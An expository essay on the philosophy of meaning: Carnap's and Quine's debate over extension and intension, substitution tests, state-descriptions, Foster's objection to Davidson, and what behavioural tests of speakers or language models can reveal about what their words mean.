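# Can behavioural tests fix what a model's terms mean? Extensional and intensional descriptions

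## Extension, intension and what a behavioural test records

Linguists who study an unfamiliar language and researchers who test a language model often work in the same way. They present something, note the response, and infer from many responses what the words mean. It is hard to tell whether that inference is sound, because two expressions can apply to exactly the same things and still differ in meaning. A list of everything a speaker calls by a word may therefore not settle what the word means. The modern philosophical debate about this problem goes back to an exchange in the 1950s between the logician Rudolf Carnap and his critic W. V. Quine, and much of its vocabulary comes from them.

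### Extension and intension

The extension of a phrase such as "creature with a heart" is the class of things it is true of. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) contains the usual example of two phrases with the same extension but different meanings, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". Suppose that every animal with one organ also has the other, though Quine himself said only "perhaps". The two phrases are then true of exactly the same animals, but one concerns an organ that pumps blood and the other an organ that filters it. People found out that the two organs go together by dissecting animals, not by reflecting on the words.

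The intension of an expression is the condition a thing must meet for the expression to apply to it. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) gave the German word "blau" as an example: its extension is the class of blue objects, and its intension is the property of being blue. In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), he also assigned extensions and intensions to names and whole sentences. The extension of a name is the object it stands for, and its intension is what Carnap called an individual concept, roughly a description that singles out one object. The extension of a sentence is only its truth value, so all true sentences have the same extension. The intension of a sentence is the proposition it expresses.

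Logicians often model an intension as a function. Its input is a possible case, a way the world might have been, and its output is the extension that the expression would have in that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) has a good illustration. "The highest mountain on earth" and "the highest mountain in the Himalayas" both pick out Everest. Now imagine a world in which Mount Rushmore rises to 30,000 feet while Everest stays at about 29,000. In that world the first phrase picks out Rushmore and the second still picks out Everest. The extensions agree in the actual world and the intensions differ. (Carnap built his possible cases out of sentences and called them state-descriptions.)

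Someone who knows a word's intension can work out whether the word applies to an object by examining the object. Carnap described a field linguist as working in the opposite order, first finding that a word applies to certain objects and later determining the condition for applying it. The second step is difficult because many conditions can pick out the same class of objects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* traces versions of the distinction between extension and intension to the Port-Royal Logic and John Stuart Mill, but the modern discussion starts with a paper that the German logician Gottlob Frege published in 1892. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both designate Venus, but a person can learn some astronomy from hearing that the morning star is the evening star and nothing from hearing that the morning star is the morning star. Frege called the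 object that a name designates the name's reference. The two names have the same reference but differ in what he called sense, which has to do with how each presents the object. Carnap's terms derive from Frege's but are not exact equivalents. Frege allowed logically equivalent sentences to differ in sense, whereas Carnap gave two sentences the same intension whenever the rules of the language alone guarantee that they have the same truth value, so an intension is coarser than a Fregean sense.

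### The substitution test

One can test which of these notions matters in a given sentence by swapping one expression for another and checking whether the truth value changes. In "Rex is a creature with a heart", replacing the heart phrase with the kidney phrase does not change the truth value. "Necessarily, every creature with a heart is a creature with a heart" is true, but it becomes false if the kidney phrase replaces the last four words, because an animal could have a heart and no kidneys.

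The part of a sentence that surrounds an expression is its context, and the test sorts contexts into three kinds.

- In an extensional context, swapping expressions with the same extension never changes the truth value.
- In an intensional context, that swap can change the truth value, but swapping expressions with the same intension cannot.
- In a hyperintensional context, even a swap of expressions with the same intension can change the truth value.

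"It is not the case that" creates an extensional context, "necessarily" an intensional one, and "believes that" a hyperintensional one. Equilateral triangles and equiangular triangles are the same triangles in every possible case, yet a schoolchild may believe that a figure is an equilateral triangle without believing that it is an equiangular one. Carnap observed in 1947 that belief sentences are neither extensional nor intensional. The philosopher M. J. Cresswell introduced the word "hyperintensional" in 1975, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021). Many people also use "intensional" more loosely, for every context that is not extensional, including belief. The narrower definition has the advantage of distinguishing "necessarily" from "believes that".

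What the substitution test can establish depends on the language used. Quine considered a language with predicates, "not", "and", "or" and the quantifiers "every" and "some", but with nothing like "necessarily". All its contexts are extensional, so the heart phrase and the kidney phrase pass the test in every sentence, which shows only that they are true of the same things. If the language also had "necessarily", passing would show that two expressions agree in meaning. But Quine compared this argument to "a closed curve in space", objecting that "necessarily", in the sense the test needs, makes sense only to someone who already understands truth by virtue of meaning, which was the notion he had set out to explain.

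The sentences that sort contexts in this way are English sentences about expressions, so it helps to distinguish the language being described, called the object language, from the language of the description, called the metalanguage. When Carnap explained in English that the moon has to be blue for the German sentence "der Mond ist blau" to be true, German was the object language and English the metalanguage. The two languages need not have the same resources, so one can ask whether a metalanguage without the word "necessarily" could describe an object language that contains it.

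### Three strengths of behavioural evidence

A behavioural test uses only a system's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure or history. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) observes that research on language technology has mostly taken this approach, judging systems by whether they can carry out tasks that people believe require understanding. In Carnap's version, the subject is a German speaker named Karl. A linguist shows Karl various things and notes for each one whether he is willing to apply a given word to it, denies that the word applies, or will do neither.

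Such an investigation produces a finite record. A speaker of an unknown language might apply the word "brell" to a dog, a heron and a carp, and deny it of an oak and a stone. "Brell" might then mean "creature with a heart" or "animal", and testing the word on a jellyfish, an animal with no heart, would help to decide between them. With more tests the linguist can rule out more candidates, but each generalisation still covers things that were not tested. Carnap listed the ordinary difficulties: the linguist may misunderstand an answer, the speaker may be wrong about the object, and inductive inference is always uncertain. He did not think that these put linguistics in a worse position than any other empirical science, and he took his opponents to agree with him on this point.

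Stronger evidence would be a complete record, which nobody could collect, with a yes or no for every animal, plant and stone that ever exists. This would settle the extension of "brell" without induction. But "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" would both still fit the record, and there would be no further specimens to test. Carnap let his readers make the tested region as large as they liked, up to the whole world, and pointed out that two linguists who agreed about everything in it could still ascribe different intensions to the word.

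The strongest evidence of this kind is the complete set of dispositions over all possible inputs. A disposition is how a system would respond to an input, whether or not anyone ever supplies it. One possible input describes an animal with a heart and no kidneys. If the speaker would call such an animal "brell", the kidney hypothesis is ruled out. More generally, the complete set distinguishes any two intensions that differ in some describable case, provided that the speaker has a settled response to the case and takes the description as the linguist intended it. It cannot distinguish two conditions that coincide in every possible case, such as being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle.

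For Carnap, this last body of evidence fixes the intension almost by definition. On his account, to have a property as the intension of a word is to be disposed to apply the word to all and only the things with that property. Anyone who thinks that meaning something by a word involves more than being disposed to use it a certain way will reject this definition, and will need another reason to believe that the complete dispositions fix the intension.

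A language model's inputs are strings of text, and *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines such a model's behaviour as the probabilities it computes for strings. When a model's output involves chance, a single answer is one draw from a distribution, so finding the model's disposition on even one input may take many repetitions. The set of all possible inputs is enormous, but if the model accepts only text, the set can include descriptions of a carp and not the fish itself.

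### Three questions about behaviour and meaning

People who ask whether behaviour fixes meaning may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Whether an investigator can identify a meaning from finite evidence is a separate question from whether the totality of behaviour determines that meaning. If behaviour does determine meaning, two speakers with all the same dispositions cannot mean different things. A person may answer no to the first question and yes to the second, just as they may believe that a coin has an exact bias that no finite series of tosses will reveal.

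The remaining question, whether extensional vocabulary is enough to describe meanings, concerns the metalanguage rather than the evidence. Set theory is an extensional language, but we can use it to describe the intension of "creature with a heart" as a set of pairs, each consisting of a possible case and the class of animals that have hearts in that case. We can describe the intension of "creature with kidneys" in the same way. Even if both descriptions are correct, they don't help the linguist determine which intension "brell" has.

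Carnap's position shows that the questions are independent. *Semantics*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, reports that he conjectured from 1934 onwards that an extensional language can translate every intensional one. In 1955 he rejected what the supplement calls "a different extensionality thesis", that there is no fact of the matter about translation beyond facts about extension. The conjecture and the rejection are compatible, because one can state a semantics in extensional terms and still need more than extensions to find out which semantics is right.

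### A second use of "intensional"

Mathematicians and computer scientists use "extensional" and "intensional" in a different sense. As Selinger (2008) explains in *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus*, two functions are extensionally equal if they give the same output for every input, and intensionally equal if essentially the same formula defines both. How long a program takes and how much memory it uses are intensional questions because they concern how the program reaches its output.

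Take the rules x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1. Given 5, the first adds 1 to get 6, while the second adds 2 to get 7, then subtracts 1 to get 6. The outputs agree for every number, so the functions are extensionally equal, but the procedures differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the lambda calculus, a notation for functions as rules, warns that philosophers' and computer scientists' terminologies conflict here. Because arithmetic is the same in every possible world, the two rules have the same intension in the philosopher's sense. The difference between the procedures, which a computer scientist calls intensional, is hyperintensional in the philosopher's terms. Part of the difficulty is that intensionality has no agreed definition. *Intensionality, Definability and Computation* (2017) calls it a "loose baggy monster". Extensionality for functions is an exact principle: f = g if and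 only if f(x) = g(x) for every x.

The ambiguity matters for behavioural tests because a full table of a system's responses to all possible inputs is extensional in the computer scientist's sense: it only lists inputs and outputs. The same table is also the best possible behavioural evidence about intensions in Carnap's sense. Even if input-output records cannot reveal a system's procedure, they might still reveal whether a word means "creature with a heart" or "creature with kidneys".

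A recent experiment involves both uses. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) described a universe of six people who are one another's friends, enemies, parents and children, then asked questions such as who Amber's parent's friend is. The right answer is a person, such as Felicia, in the task they call Extensional, and the formula friend(parent(amber)) in the task they call Intensional. Five language models from 2024 and 2025 gave the right formula 95.0% of the time and the right person 79.8% of the time. The 32 human participants did better on persons (82.8%) than on formulas (71.1%). The humans saw only phrases with two relations, while the models also saw longer ones, but the contrast held when the researchers compared both groups on the short phrases alone.

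The formula draws finer distinctions than an intension in Carnap's sense. If everyone has exactly one friend and friendship is mutual, as in a simplified universe printed in the paper, then "Amber's friend's friend" is Amber in every possible arrangement, although friend(friend(amber)) and amber are different formulas. A system might also produce the formula in more than one way. Evelo and colleagues point out that when the names are ordinary English, one can do the task without the universe by rearranging the words of the question and adding brackets. They therefore ran a version with arbitrary letters in place of names and relations, with answers such as x(k(h)). The averages they report imply that the models still got about 93% of these formulas right. This is evidence against mere copying, but the models could have either worked out the structure of the phrase or translated it piece by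 piece using the list of letters in the prompt.

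## Carnap's extensional metalanguage: describing necessity without the word

In *Meaning and Necessity*, Carnap set up a formal language with a sign for "necessarily". He argued that he could have explained all of it, including that sign, in a language with no word for necessity. If he was right, extensional vocabulary is enough to state the semantics of at least one intensional language. He reached this position by weakening a much bolder one he had held in the 1920s.

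### From doctrine to conjecture

In the *Aufbau* (1928), Carnap tried to construct the concepts of science from a few basic ones. He maintained that one can always replace a term for a property with a term for the class of things that have it, without changing any statement's truth value. He even thought he could show the stronger claim that "there are no intensional statements. All statements are extensional" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

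By 1934, when he published *The Logical Syntax of Language*, Carnap had decided that this was a mistake, one Wittgenstein and Russell had also made. All three had overlooked how many different languages are possible. Some are plainly intensional, and the old arguments showed only that an extensional language could exist, not that every language had to be extensional. Carnap had also adopted his principle of tolerance, which lets anyone construct a language as they see fit, so he no longer had grounds for ruling intensional languages out. He kept only a modest form of the thesis of extensionality, that for any intensional language one can construct an extensional language into which it can be translated.

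Carnap translated sentences about necessity into sentences about sentences. "It is necessary that A or not A" becomes "The sentence 'A or not A' is analytic", where an analytic sentence is, roughly, one whose truth follows from the rules of its language. The second version attributes a property to a sentence that it mentions by name, and its truth value stays the same if we substitute another name for that sentence. This version can even be expressed in arithmetic, because Kurt Gödel had shown how to give every formula a code number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Logical Syntax of Language*, Carnap was the first to use Gödel's technique for a philosophical purpose, and he needed a more expressive language than the richer of his two example languages to define logical consequence for it. An extensional metalanguage can therefore have considerable expressive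 power.

Carnap proposed the thesis "merely as a conjecture". He knew how to translate the familiar intensional sentences, but someone might discover an unfamiliar kind that his method could not translate. In *Meaning and Necessity* he still thought that nobody knew whether an extensional language could express all of logic and science. He saw the choice between extensional and intensional languages as partly a matter of convenience, since intensional languages allow simpler sentences but need more complicated rules.

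Carnap also had to persuade Quine, who had been arguing through the 1940s that necessity breaks the ordinary rules of logic. *Carnap's work on modal logic* (Tuboly, 2024) discusses one of Quine's examples. The number 9 is necessarily greater than 7, but the number of planets, then believed to be nine, is not necessarily greater than 7. In a 1947 letter, the philosopher Nelson Goodman jokingly compared belief in intensions to belief in God. He wrote that the logician Alonzo Church was devout, that Quine found the idea of God unclear but could not cast Him off, and that Goodman himself expected to get along without Him. In 1963 Carnap said he wanted to make necessity acceptable even to philosophers who claimed to understand only extensional languages, provided that they accepted variables for higher types of classes, such as classes of classes.

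### Four state-descriptions

The construction is easiest to follow in a very small language. Let it have two atomic sentences, H for "Scott is human" and F for "Scott is a featherless biped". (Carnap used Walter Scott in his examples too, but he built "featherless biped" from two predicates.) A state-description is a set that contains, for each atomic sentence, either that sentence or its negation, and nothing else. With two atomic sentences there are four:

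1. H and F. Scott is human and is a featherless biped, as he actually was.
2. H and not F. Scott is human but has one leg.
3. Not H and F. Scott belongs to some featherless species of bird.
4. Neither H nor F. Scott is a horse.

The range of a sentence is the set of state-descriptions in which it holds. An atomic sentence holds in the state-descriptions that contain it, "not A" holds wherever A does not, and "A if and only if B" holds wherever A and B both hold or both fail. Carnap called a sentence L-true if it holds in every state-description, and two sentences L-equivalent if they have the same range.

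His rule for the necessity sign N is that N(A) holds in a state-description if and only if A holds in every state-description. In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap*, N(A) is true exactly when A is logically valid. These are the results for some sentences of the small language:

| Sentence | Range | Truth value in the actual case (1) |
|---|---|---|
| H | 1, 2 | true |
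| F | 1, 3 | true |
| H if and only if H | 1, 2, 3, 4 | true |
| H if and only if F | 1, 4 | true |
| N(H if and only if H) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | true |
| N(H if and only if F) | none | false |

H and F are both true, so they have the same extension. Replacing the second H in "H if and only if H" with F leaves the sentence true, but under N the same replacement turns a true sentence into a false one. N therefore creates a non-extensional context.

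The necessity operator N is intensional in Carnap's narrow sense, because the range of N(A) depends only on the range of A. Four state-descriptions give sixteen possible ranges, and so sixteen propositions. N takes the full range to itself and the other fifteen to the empty range, which makes it a function from ranges to ranges, just as "not" is. David Lewis made the same point about intensional semantics in general in *'Tensions*, where he remarked that when one states semantic rules wholly in terms of intensions, it looks "as if we've gone purely extensional instead". N seems irregular only if we expect the truth value of A to settle the truth value of N(A).

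The example depends on H and F being logically independent. If the atomic sentences had been "Scott is a bachelor" and "Scott is married", one of the four state-descriptions would make him a married bachelor, and "necessarily, if Scott is a bachelor then he is not married" would be false. To fix this, Carnap suggested in 1952 adding meaning postulates, sentences that every admissible state-description has to satisfy. A postulate that no bachelor is married removes the unwanted case. Whoever constructs the language decides which cases to remove, and could also adopt a postulate that all and only humans are featherless bipeds. That postulate would remove cases 2 and 3 and make H and F L-equivalent, without changing the actual extension of either predicate.

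### Removing the intensional words

Carnap's argument about metalanguages, which Zecevic (2008) follows step by step in *Meaning and Modality by Carnap and Kripke*, begins with M, a version of English with some technical terms added. M has two phrases for every predicate, such as "the class Human" and "the property Human", so each predicate seems to stand for two objects. Carnap thought that M only had two ways of speaking. He therefore constructed a neutral metalanguage, M′, which replaces both phrases with the single term "Human" and doesn't use the words "class" and "property".

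Giving up the two phrases creates a difficulty with identity. Carnap assumes that the predicates "human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same things, so the class Human is the same as the class Featherless Biped. The property Human, however, is not the same as the property Featherless Biped. "Human is the same as Featherless Biped" would blur this difference, so M′ has no such sentences. It instead has the relations of equivalence and L-equivalence. Human is equivalent to Featherless Biped, which corresponds to sameness of class, but not L-equivalent to it, which corresponds to difference of property. Every distinction that M can express has a counterpart in M′.

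M′ is still not extensional, and Carnap traced this to three of its terms. The first is "necessary", which fails the substitution test for the reason just given. The second is "L-equivalent" when it stands between terms like Human and Featherless Biped. "Human is L-equivalent to Human" is true, but replacing the second Human with Featherless Biped makes it false. The third is "L-designates", which relates a predicate to its intension. The predicate "H" L-designates Human but not Featherless Biped, though the two terms have the same extension.

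If we strike out every sentence of M′ that contains any of these, we are left with the extensional metalanguage Me. In Me we can still call two *sentences* of the object language L-equivalent, because that means only that their ranges are the same set, however we name the sentences or the sets.

Carnap then went through the kinds of rule that a semantics needs, asking whether Me can contain them.

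- Rules of formation define the sentences of the object language. One such rule is that if A is a sentence, then "N" followed by A in brackets is also a sentence. The rule mentions the sign N by name and does not use it.
- Rules of designation connect the basic vocabulary to the world. For example, "s" designates Walter Scott and "H" designates Human. Designation, unlike L-designation, is an extensional relation, so these rules can stay.
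- Rules of truth give the conditions for the simplest sentences. A predicate followed by a name is true if and only if what the predicate designates applies to the individual that the name designates.
- Rules of ranges determine the state-descriptions in which each sentence holds, and the rule for N is one of them. "Every state-description" is an ordinary "every" whose range is a collection of sets of sentences.

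So Me can contain everything Carnap used to explain N, but not a translation of N, because a translation would create a non-extensional context, and Me has none.

Carnap rejected the principle that a metalanguage must contain a translation of every expression it describes, so he did not consider Me too poor for lacking a word for necessity. He counted a semantical description as complete if it is enough for understanding every sentence of the object language. A reader who has never met a word for necessity can learn from the rule for N that N(H) is false because H fails in some state-descriptions, and can work out the truth conditions of any other sentence containing N in the same way. Similarly, a person can learn a foreign word from a long explanation even if their own language has no single word for it.

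Carnap also supported this by observing that every sentence with N has the same range as some sentence without it. For example, N(H if and only if F) has the empty range, like "H and not H", and N(H if and only if H) has the full range, like "H or not H". If a quantifier stands outside N, as in "for every x, necessarily x is human", the sentence is equivalent to "necessarily, for every x, x is human", where N again governs a complete sentence. Carnap inferred that if Me suffices for the semantics of the object language without N, it also suffices when N is present. The sentences without N translate those with N only in a weak sense, since sentences with the same range can differ a good deal in structure. These pairs do not meet Carnap's stricter standard of synonymy, which he called intensional isomorphism.

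There is also no general method for finding the counterpart of a sentence with N. If a sentence A of ordinary quantified logic is not a logical truth, Carnap's rule makes "not N(A)" L-true. A procedure that could list every L-truth would therefore eventually list either A or "not N(A)", and we could wait to see which appeared to decide whether A was a logical truth. Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every sentence, so no workable set of axioms yields all the L-truths of Carnap's quantified language. A description can therefore be complete in Carnap's sense without giving people a way to find out which sentences are true.

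Carnap's N means only logical necessity, because his state-descriptions include every combination of atomic sentences. Saul Kripke's later semantics covers many other kinds of necessity by letting the set of possible worlds vary and by specifying which worlds are possible relative to which. Logicians usually write that semantics in set theory, which is extensional. Carnap himself moved in a similar direction, and by 1963, as Tuboly notes, he preferred models to sets of sentences as representations of possible states. These developments support the thesis of extensionality for idioms of necessity, but they do not prove it in general, since there could still be an intensional idiom that no one knows how to treat.

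### Two true statements and one rule

The table of ranges contains no information about human beings. The range of H is cases 1 and 2 because those are the two sets that contain the sentence H, and it would be the same if H meant "Scott is Scottish". An interpretation also requires the rules of designation, so the intension of "H" has to come from the rule that "H" designates Human.

Designation in Me is extensional, so if all and only humans are featherless bipeds, "'H' designates Featherless Biped" is true as well as "'H' designates Human". M′ could distinguish the two statements by using "L-designates", but Carnap has removed that term from Me.

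The difficulty is sharper if we swap the predicates' meanings, so that "H" means featherless biped and "F" means human. Since the two classes coincide, every atomic sentence keeps its truth value. The ranges also stay the same, because they depend only on which sentences belong to which sets. The sentences with N therefore keep their truth values too. For example, N(H if and only if F) was false and is still false. Even a complete list of the true sentences of the object language, including those about necessity, fits both assignments of meaning. We can tell from the sentences with N that H and F differ in intension, but not which predicate has which intension.

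"'H' designates Human" is the rule because, for Carnap, the rules of a semantical system are parts of a definition. As Zecevic explains, they define terms such as "designates in S", where S is the language in question, and pure semantics consists of these definitions and their consequences. "'H' designates Human" follows from the definition alone, whereas "'H' designates Featherless Biped" follows only if we add a zoological fact. In *Carnap's Semantics in Retrospect* (1973), Jaakko Hintikka quotes a passage that fits this reading, in which Carnap holds that a semantical rule primarily fixes an intension, and fixes an extension only with the help of the facts.

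This is a good answer, but it depends on a sentence's status as a rule, not on its truth. Someone given all the true sentences of Me in random order, without being told which ones Carnap had laid down as rules, would find both designation statements and have no reason to prefer either. Marking the rules solves the problem, and the marking can be extensional, since "this sentence is on the list of rules" is a remark about a sentence. The reader then has to understand the English word "human" and assign its intension to "H". No sentence of Me states that "H" has that intension and not the other.

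A present-day logician could instead give "H" its intension as a set of pairs, the set-theoretic description mentioned earlier. The sets for "human" and "featherless biped" differ in cases like 2 and 3, so the logician can tell the two apart. But the metalanguage then needs the phrase "is human in case w", where w may be a case that never occurs. Someone who finds necessity obscure may find that phrase no clearer.

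### Foster's objection to Davidson

Donald Davidson ran into the same problem when he tried to explain meaning in natural languages. He had already written a long critique of *Meaning and Necessity*, published in 1963, in which he had reservations about, among other things, the possibility of an extensional metalanguage. According to *Compositionality in Davidson's Early Work* (Pagin, 2019), he wanted a theory showing how knowing a finite number of features of a language is enough to understand all its sentences. He thought he had found the right form for it in Alfred Tarski's work on truth.

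In *Truth and Meaning* (1967), Davidson proposed that a theory of truth for a language could serve as a theory of meaning. A fragment of such a theory for German might have these axioms: "Sokrates" refers to Socrates; "ist ein Mensch" is true of a thing if and only if the thing is human; and a name followed by a predicate makes a true sentence if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to. From these we can derive that "Sokrates ist ein Mensch" is true if and only if Socrates is human. The theory is extensional and never uses the words "means that".

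The obvious worry is that "if and only if" requires only that the two sides have the same truth value. Davidson discussed the theorem that "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, which is correct but useless as an account of the English sentence. He did not regard an odd theorem as a fault in itself, because a theory had to give correct results for every sentence based on the sentence's structure. He doubted that a theory that did this could produce the theorem about grass. An axiom that brought grass into the truth conditions of "snow is white" would also affect "snow is cold" and "that is snow".

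John Foster showed in *Meaning and Truth Theory* (1976) that this defence fails. One can systematically alter the axioms so that every theorem remains true but the theory no longer gives the meanings. In the German example, one can change the second axiom to "'ist ein Mensch' is true of a thing if and only if the thing is a featherless biped". If all and only humans are featherless bipeds, every theorem about sentences containing the predicate is still true. The method also works without such a coincidence, since "human, and grass is green" applies to exactly the same things as "human" because grass is green. Someone could know every theorem of such a theory and still misunderstand all the German sentences about people.

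In his reply, also from 1976, Davidson accepted that a true theory was not enough. He held that an interpreter must also know that the theorems express what some truth theory *states*, where that theory satisfies the constraints on a good theory for the speakers concerned. Foster objected that "states that" is itself an intensional expression, since a theory can state that Socrates is human without stating that he is a featherless biped. So the account of what an interpreter knows is no longer extensional, even if the truth theory inside it is. This did not trouble Davidson, who had never aimed to do without notions such as belief and intention. He wanted only to avoid taking the notion of meaning for granted.

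He later added a footnote to *Truth and Meaning* with a different argument. The theorems are empirical generalisations about speakers, so they have to be lawlike as well as true; that is, they should also hold in cases that have not occurred. If a species of featherless two-legged birds had evolved, German speakers would presumably not have called its members "Menschen", so the altered axiom fails. The requirement is less effective against replacing "creature with a heart" with "creature with kidneys", if some law of physiology keeps the two organs together. It cannot rule out replacing "equilateral triangle" with "equiangular triangle".

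Foster's altered theory and the second designation statement in Me are both true and extensional, but they convey the wrong meaning. Carnap excluded the second statement because, unlike the first, it was not a rule. Davidson excluded the altered theory by appealing to what a suitably tested theory states. Neither added further extensional truths about what the words apply to.

Carnap could settle which sentence was the rule by writing it down. He had invented the language, so no observation of anyone's behaviour could have shown him to be mistaken about what "H" designates in it. Davidson's German speakers, however, already had a language before anyone wrote a theory about it. A linguist who writes "'Mensch' designates Human" in a notebook is proposing a hypothesis, and "'Mensch' designates Featherless Biped" fits the same observed applications. The linguist can write either entry as a rule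 in Me, but Me provides no evidence for choosing between them. To defend his 1955 view that the choice is a question of fact, Carnap needed evidence about speakers.

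## Horse, or horse or unicorn: asking about possible cases

Carnap proposed asking a speaker about animals that do not exist, to get evidence of what he means by a word. His 1955 paper was mainly an answer to Quine, who doubted that anything in natural languages corresponds to the logicians' notions of intension and synonymy, and who wanted behavioural criteria for them. Carnap thought that a concept of formal semantics could be justified without corresponding to anything in natural languages, if it was useful in building new ones. But showing that it was useful would take a long time, and a working procedure for finding the intensions of ordinary words would answer Quine sooner.

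### Sorting what exists

Carnap's linguist, who knows no German at first, sorts things by how Karl responds to words for observable things, such as "Hund" (dog). The more things Karl leaves undecided, the vaguer the word is, provided he doesn't merely lack facts about them.

Quine and Morton White, both critics of intensions, accepted this much as sound science. To show how it leaves the intension open, Carnap imagined two linguists who agree completely on how Karl sorts things. In a German–English dictionary, one translates "Pferd" as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, the two English phrases apply to the same animals, so nothing Karl says about an actual animal can favour either entry.

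According to what Carnap called the extensionalist thesis, once the linguists know a word's extension, they may choose any property that fits it, perhaps the simplest, and no choice is right or wrong. Carnap defended the opposite view, the intensionalist thesis, which treats each dictionary entry as an empirical hypothesis that linguists can test by observing language behaviour.

He took the extensionalist thesis from Quine's *From a Logical Point of View* (1953), which contrasted the dictionary-maker with someone who estimates the size of Hercules from his foot. The estimate may be wrong, but Hercules does have a size. Until somebody defines synonymy, Quine wrote, there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about". Quine had already argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that the available definitions fail. Synonyms can't be defined as the expressions that a dictionary pairs,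 because the dictionary-maker pairs them in the belief that they are already synonymous. Defining them as expressions that can be swapped after "necessarily" leads back into the "closed curve". And the rules of a formal language can specify which of its sentences are analytic, but not what "analytic" means.

Carnap wrote only that Quine "seems to maintain" the extensionalist thesis, and he was right to be cautious. Quine complained that nobody had explained what would make a dictionary entry correct, which is different from claiming that extensions are the only evidence a linguist could have. To answer him, Carnap needed both evidence beyond the sorting and a definition of synonymy.

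### Questions about unicorns

Carnap's linguist describes animals instead of looking for more of them. He might tell Karl, in German, about a thing that resembles a horse but has a single horn in the middle of its forehead, point at a horse and describe a thing like it with a horn added, or show a picture of a unicorn. He then asks whether Karl would apply "Pferd" to such a thing. A yes supports "horse or unicorn", and a no supports "horse". Carnap saw no objection in principle to using words like "possible case" in the questions, but the method does not need them, because the linguist can describe a case and leave open whether anything fits the description.

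Carnap did not predict Karl's answer. A German speaker could reasonably call a unicorn a "Pferd" with a horn, so "horse or unicorn" is a more reasonable entry than it looks. Whichever answer Karl gives, many rival entries remain possible, such as "horse or winged horse". To test these, the linguist starts with a specimen that Karl calls "Pferd" and describes changes to its size, shape and colour until Karl no longer applies the word. The possible kinds of object to which Karl still applies the word make up its range, and Carnap was willing to define the intension of a predicate as this range.

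The linguist can ask about cases that the laws of nature rule out. Even if Karl is convinced that every animal with a heart must have kidneys, the linguist still asks him to consider an animal with a heart but no kidneys.

In Carnap's other example, the sorting stage cannot distinguish "Einhorn" (unicorn) from "Kobold" (goblin). Karl refuses both words for every object, so both have the empty class as their extension, and a dictionary that swapped the two translations would fit his sorting just as well. Carnap argued that an extensionalist would have to attribute the general preference for the usual entries to a tradition among lexicographers. He asked whether a person who had learned both languages in daily life, without lessons or dictionaries, would accept the swapped entries, and surely nobody would. The example is effective against anyone who limits the evidence to extensions, but less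 so against Quine, who could agree that German speakers use the two words differently, in telling stories for instance, and still ask what makes one translation correct.

Carnap expected ordinary people to answer questions about things that do not exist, because they already discuss plans they may never carry out, reports that may be false, and the events of dreams and fairy tales. If Karl were unusually stubborn, the linguist could lie and claim to have seen a unicorn, though Carnap did not think this would be necessary. After writing the paper, he came across a 1953 book by the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who had given people questionnaires about pairs of sentences. Naess sometimes asked whether they could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one sentence and reject the other. Carnap thought the book contained abundant evidence for the intensionalist thesis. It is at least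 evidence that people can answer questions about imagined cases, although Naess's subjects had to compare sentences, which is a more theoretical task than applying a word.

Because Carnap defined a word's intension by the speaker's dispositions to apply it, he could define synonymy and analyticity the same way. Two expressions are synonymous for a speaker at a given time if they have the same intension for him at that time, and a sentence is analytic for him if its truth-condition includes every possible case. This definition of synonymy starts from what Karl is disposed to say and does not use "necessarily".

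### Creatures between man and hawk

When the linguist describes creatures midway between a man and a dog, or a man and a hawk, Karl often cannot say whether "Mensch" (human being) applies. He has seldom if ever thought about such creatures, and Carnap concluded that he "does not completely understand his own word". Carnap used "intensional vagueness" to mean indecision about possible kinds of thing, whether or not any exist. "Mensch" has a great deal of intensional vagueness but little extensional vagueness, because hardly any animal alive today is a doubtful case and human ancestors add relatively few.

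To allow for this, Carnap replaced the single condition for applying a word with a pair of properties, F1 and F2. Karl is disposed to apply the word to an object if and only if the object has F1, and to deny that the word applies if and only if the object has F2. Objects with neither property fall in the zone of vagueness.

Suppose the linguist describes eleven creatures, numbered by how many tenths hawk they are, from 0 (wholly human) to 10 (wholly hawk). Karl calls numbers 0 to 2 "Mensch", says numbers 6 to 10 are not, and is unsure about numbers 3 to 5. F1 is then the property of being at most two-tenths hawk, and F2 is the property of being at least six-tenths hawk. Only numbers 0 and 10 exist, so Karl sorts all actual creatures without hesitation, and his sorting of them doesn't show where F1 ends or F2 begins.

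The example also shows that the extensionalist thesis is partly right. A dictionary that ends "Mensch" at number 1 is wrong about Karl, because he applies the word to number 2. One that ends it at number 2, 3, 4 or 5 contradicts none of his answers, so choosing among those four limits is a matter of convenience. A lexicographer can be wrong about whether Karl has a zone of vagueness and how far it extends, but not about where the border runs inside it. Quine and White had expected any usable notion of intension to be a matter of degree, and Carnap's zone partly supports that view. But extensions are vague too, and nobody had rejected them for that reason.

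### The words in the descriptions

The linguist can describe a unicorn only in words that he and Karl already share. A German translation of "a thing similar to a horse" would naturally contain "Pferd", the word he is testing. Carnap addressed this problem later in the same paper, when he adapted the procedure to a robot. He required the investigator to write descriptions using only signs already interpreted, and never the predicate being tested. The linguist could also avoid "Pferd" by pointing at a horse and saying "like this one", but the rest of his description would still depend on Karl and him sharing the word "Horn".

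Carnap's linguist interprets the first words by pointing and then uses them to ask questions. But pointing at actual horns reveals the extension of "Horn" and leaves its intension open, as it did with "Pferd". A perverse linguist could suggest that "Horn" means a horn on most animals but an antler on any animal shaped like a horse. No horse-shaped animal has either, so the suggestion fits everything Karl has said about actual horns. Now suppose that Karl refuses to apply "Pferd" to a thing like this horse but with a "Horn" on its forehead.

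| | Usual dictionary | Perverse dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| "Pferd" | horse | horse or unicorn |
| "Horn" | horn | horn, but antler on horse-shaped animals |
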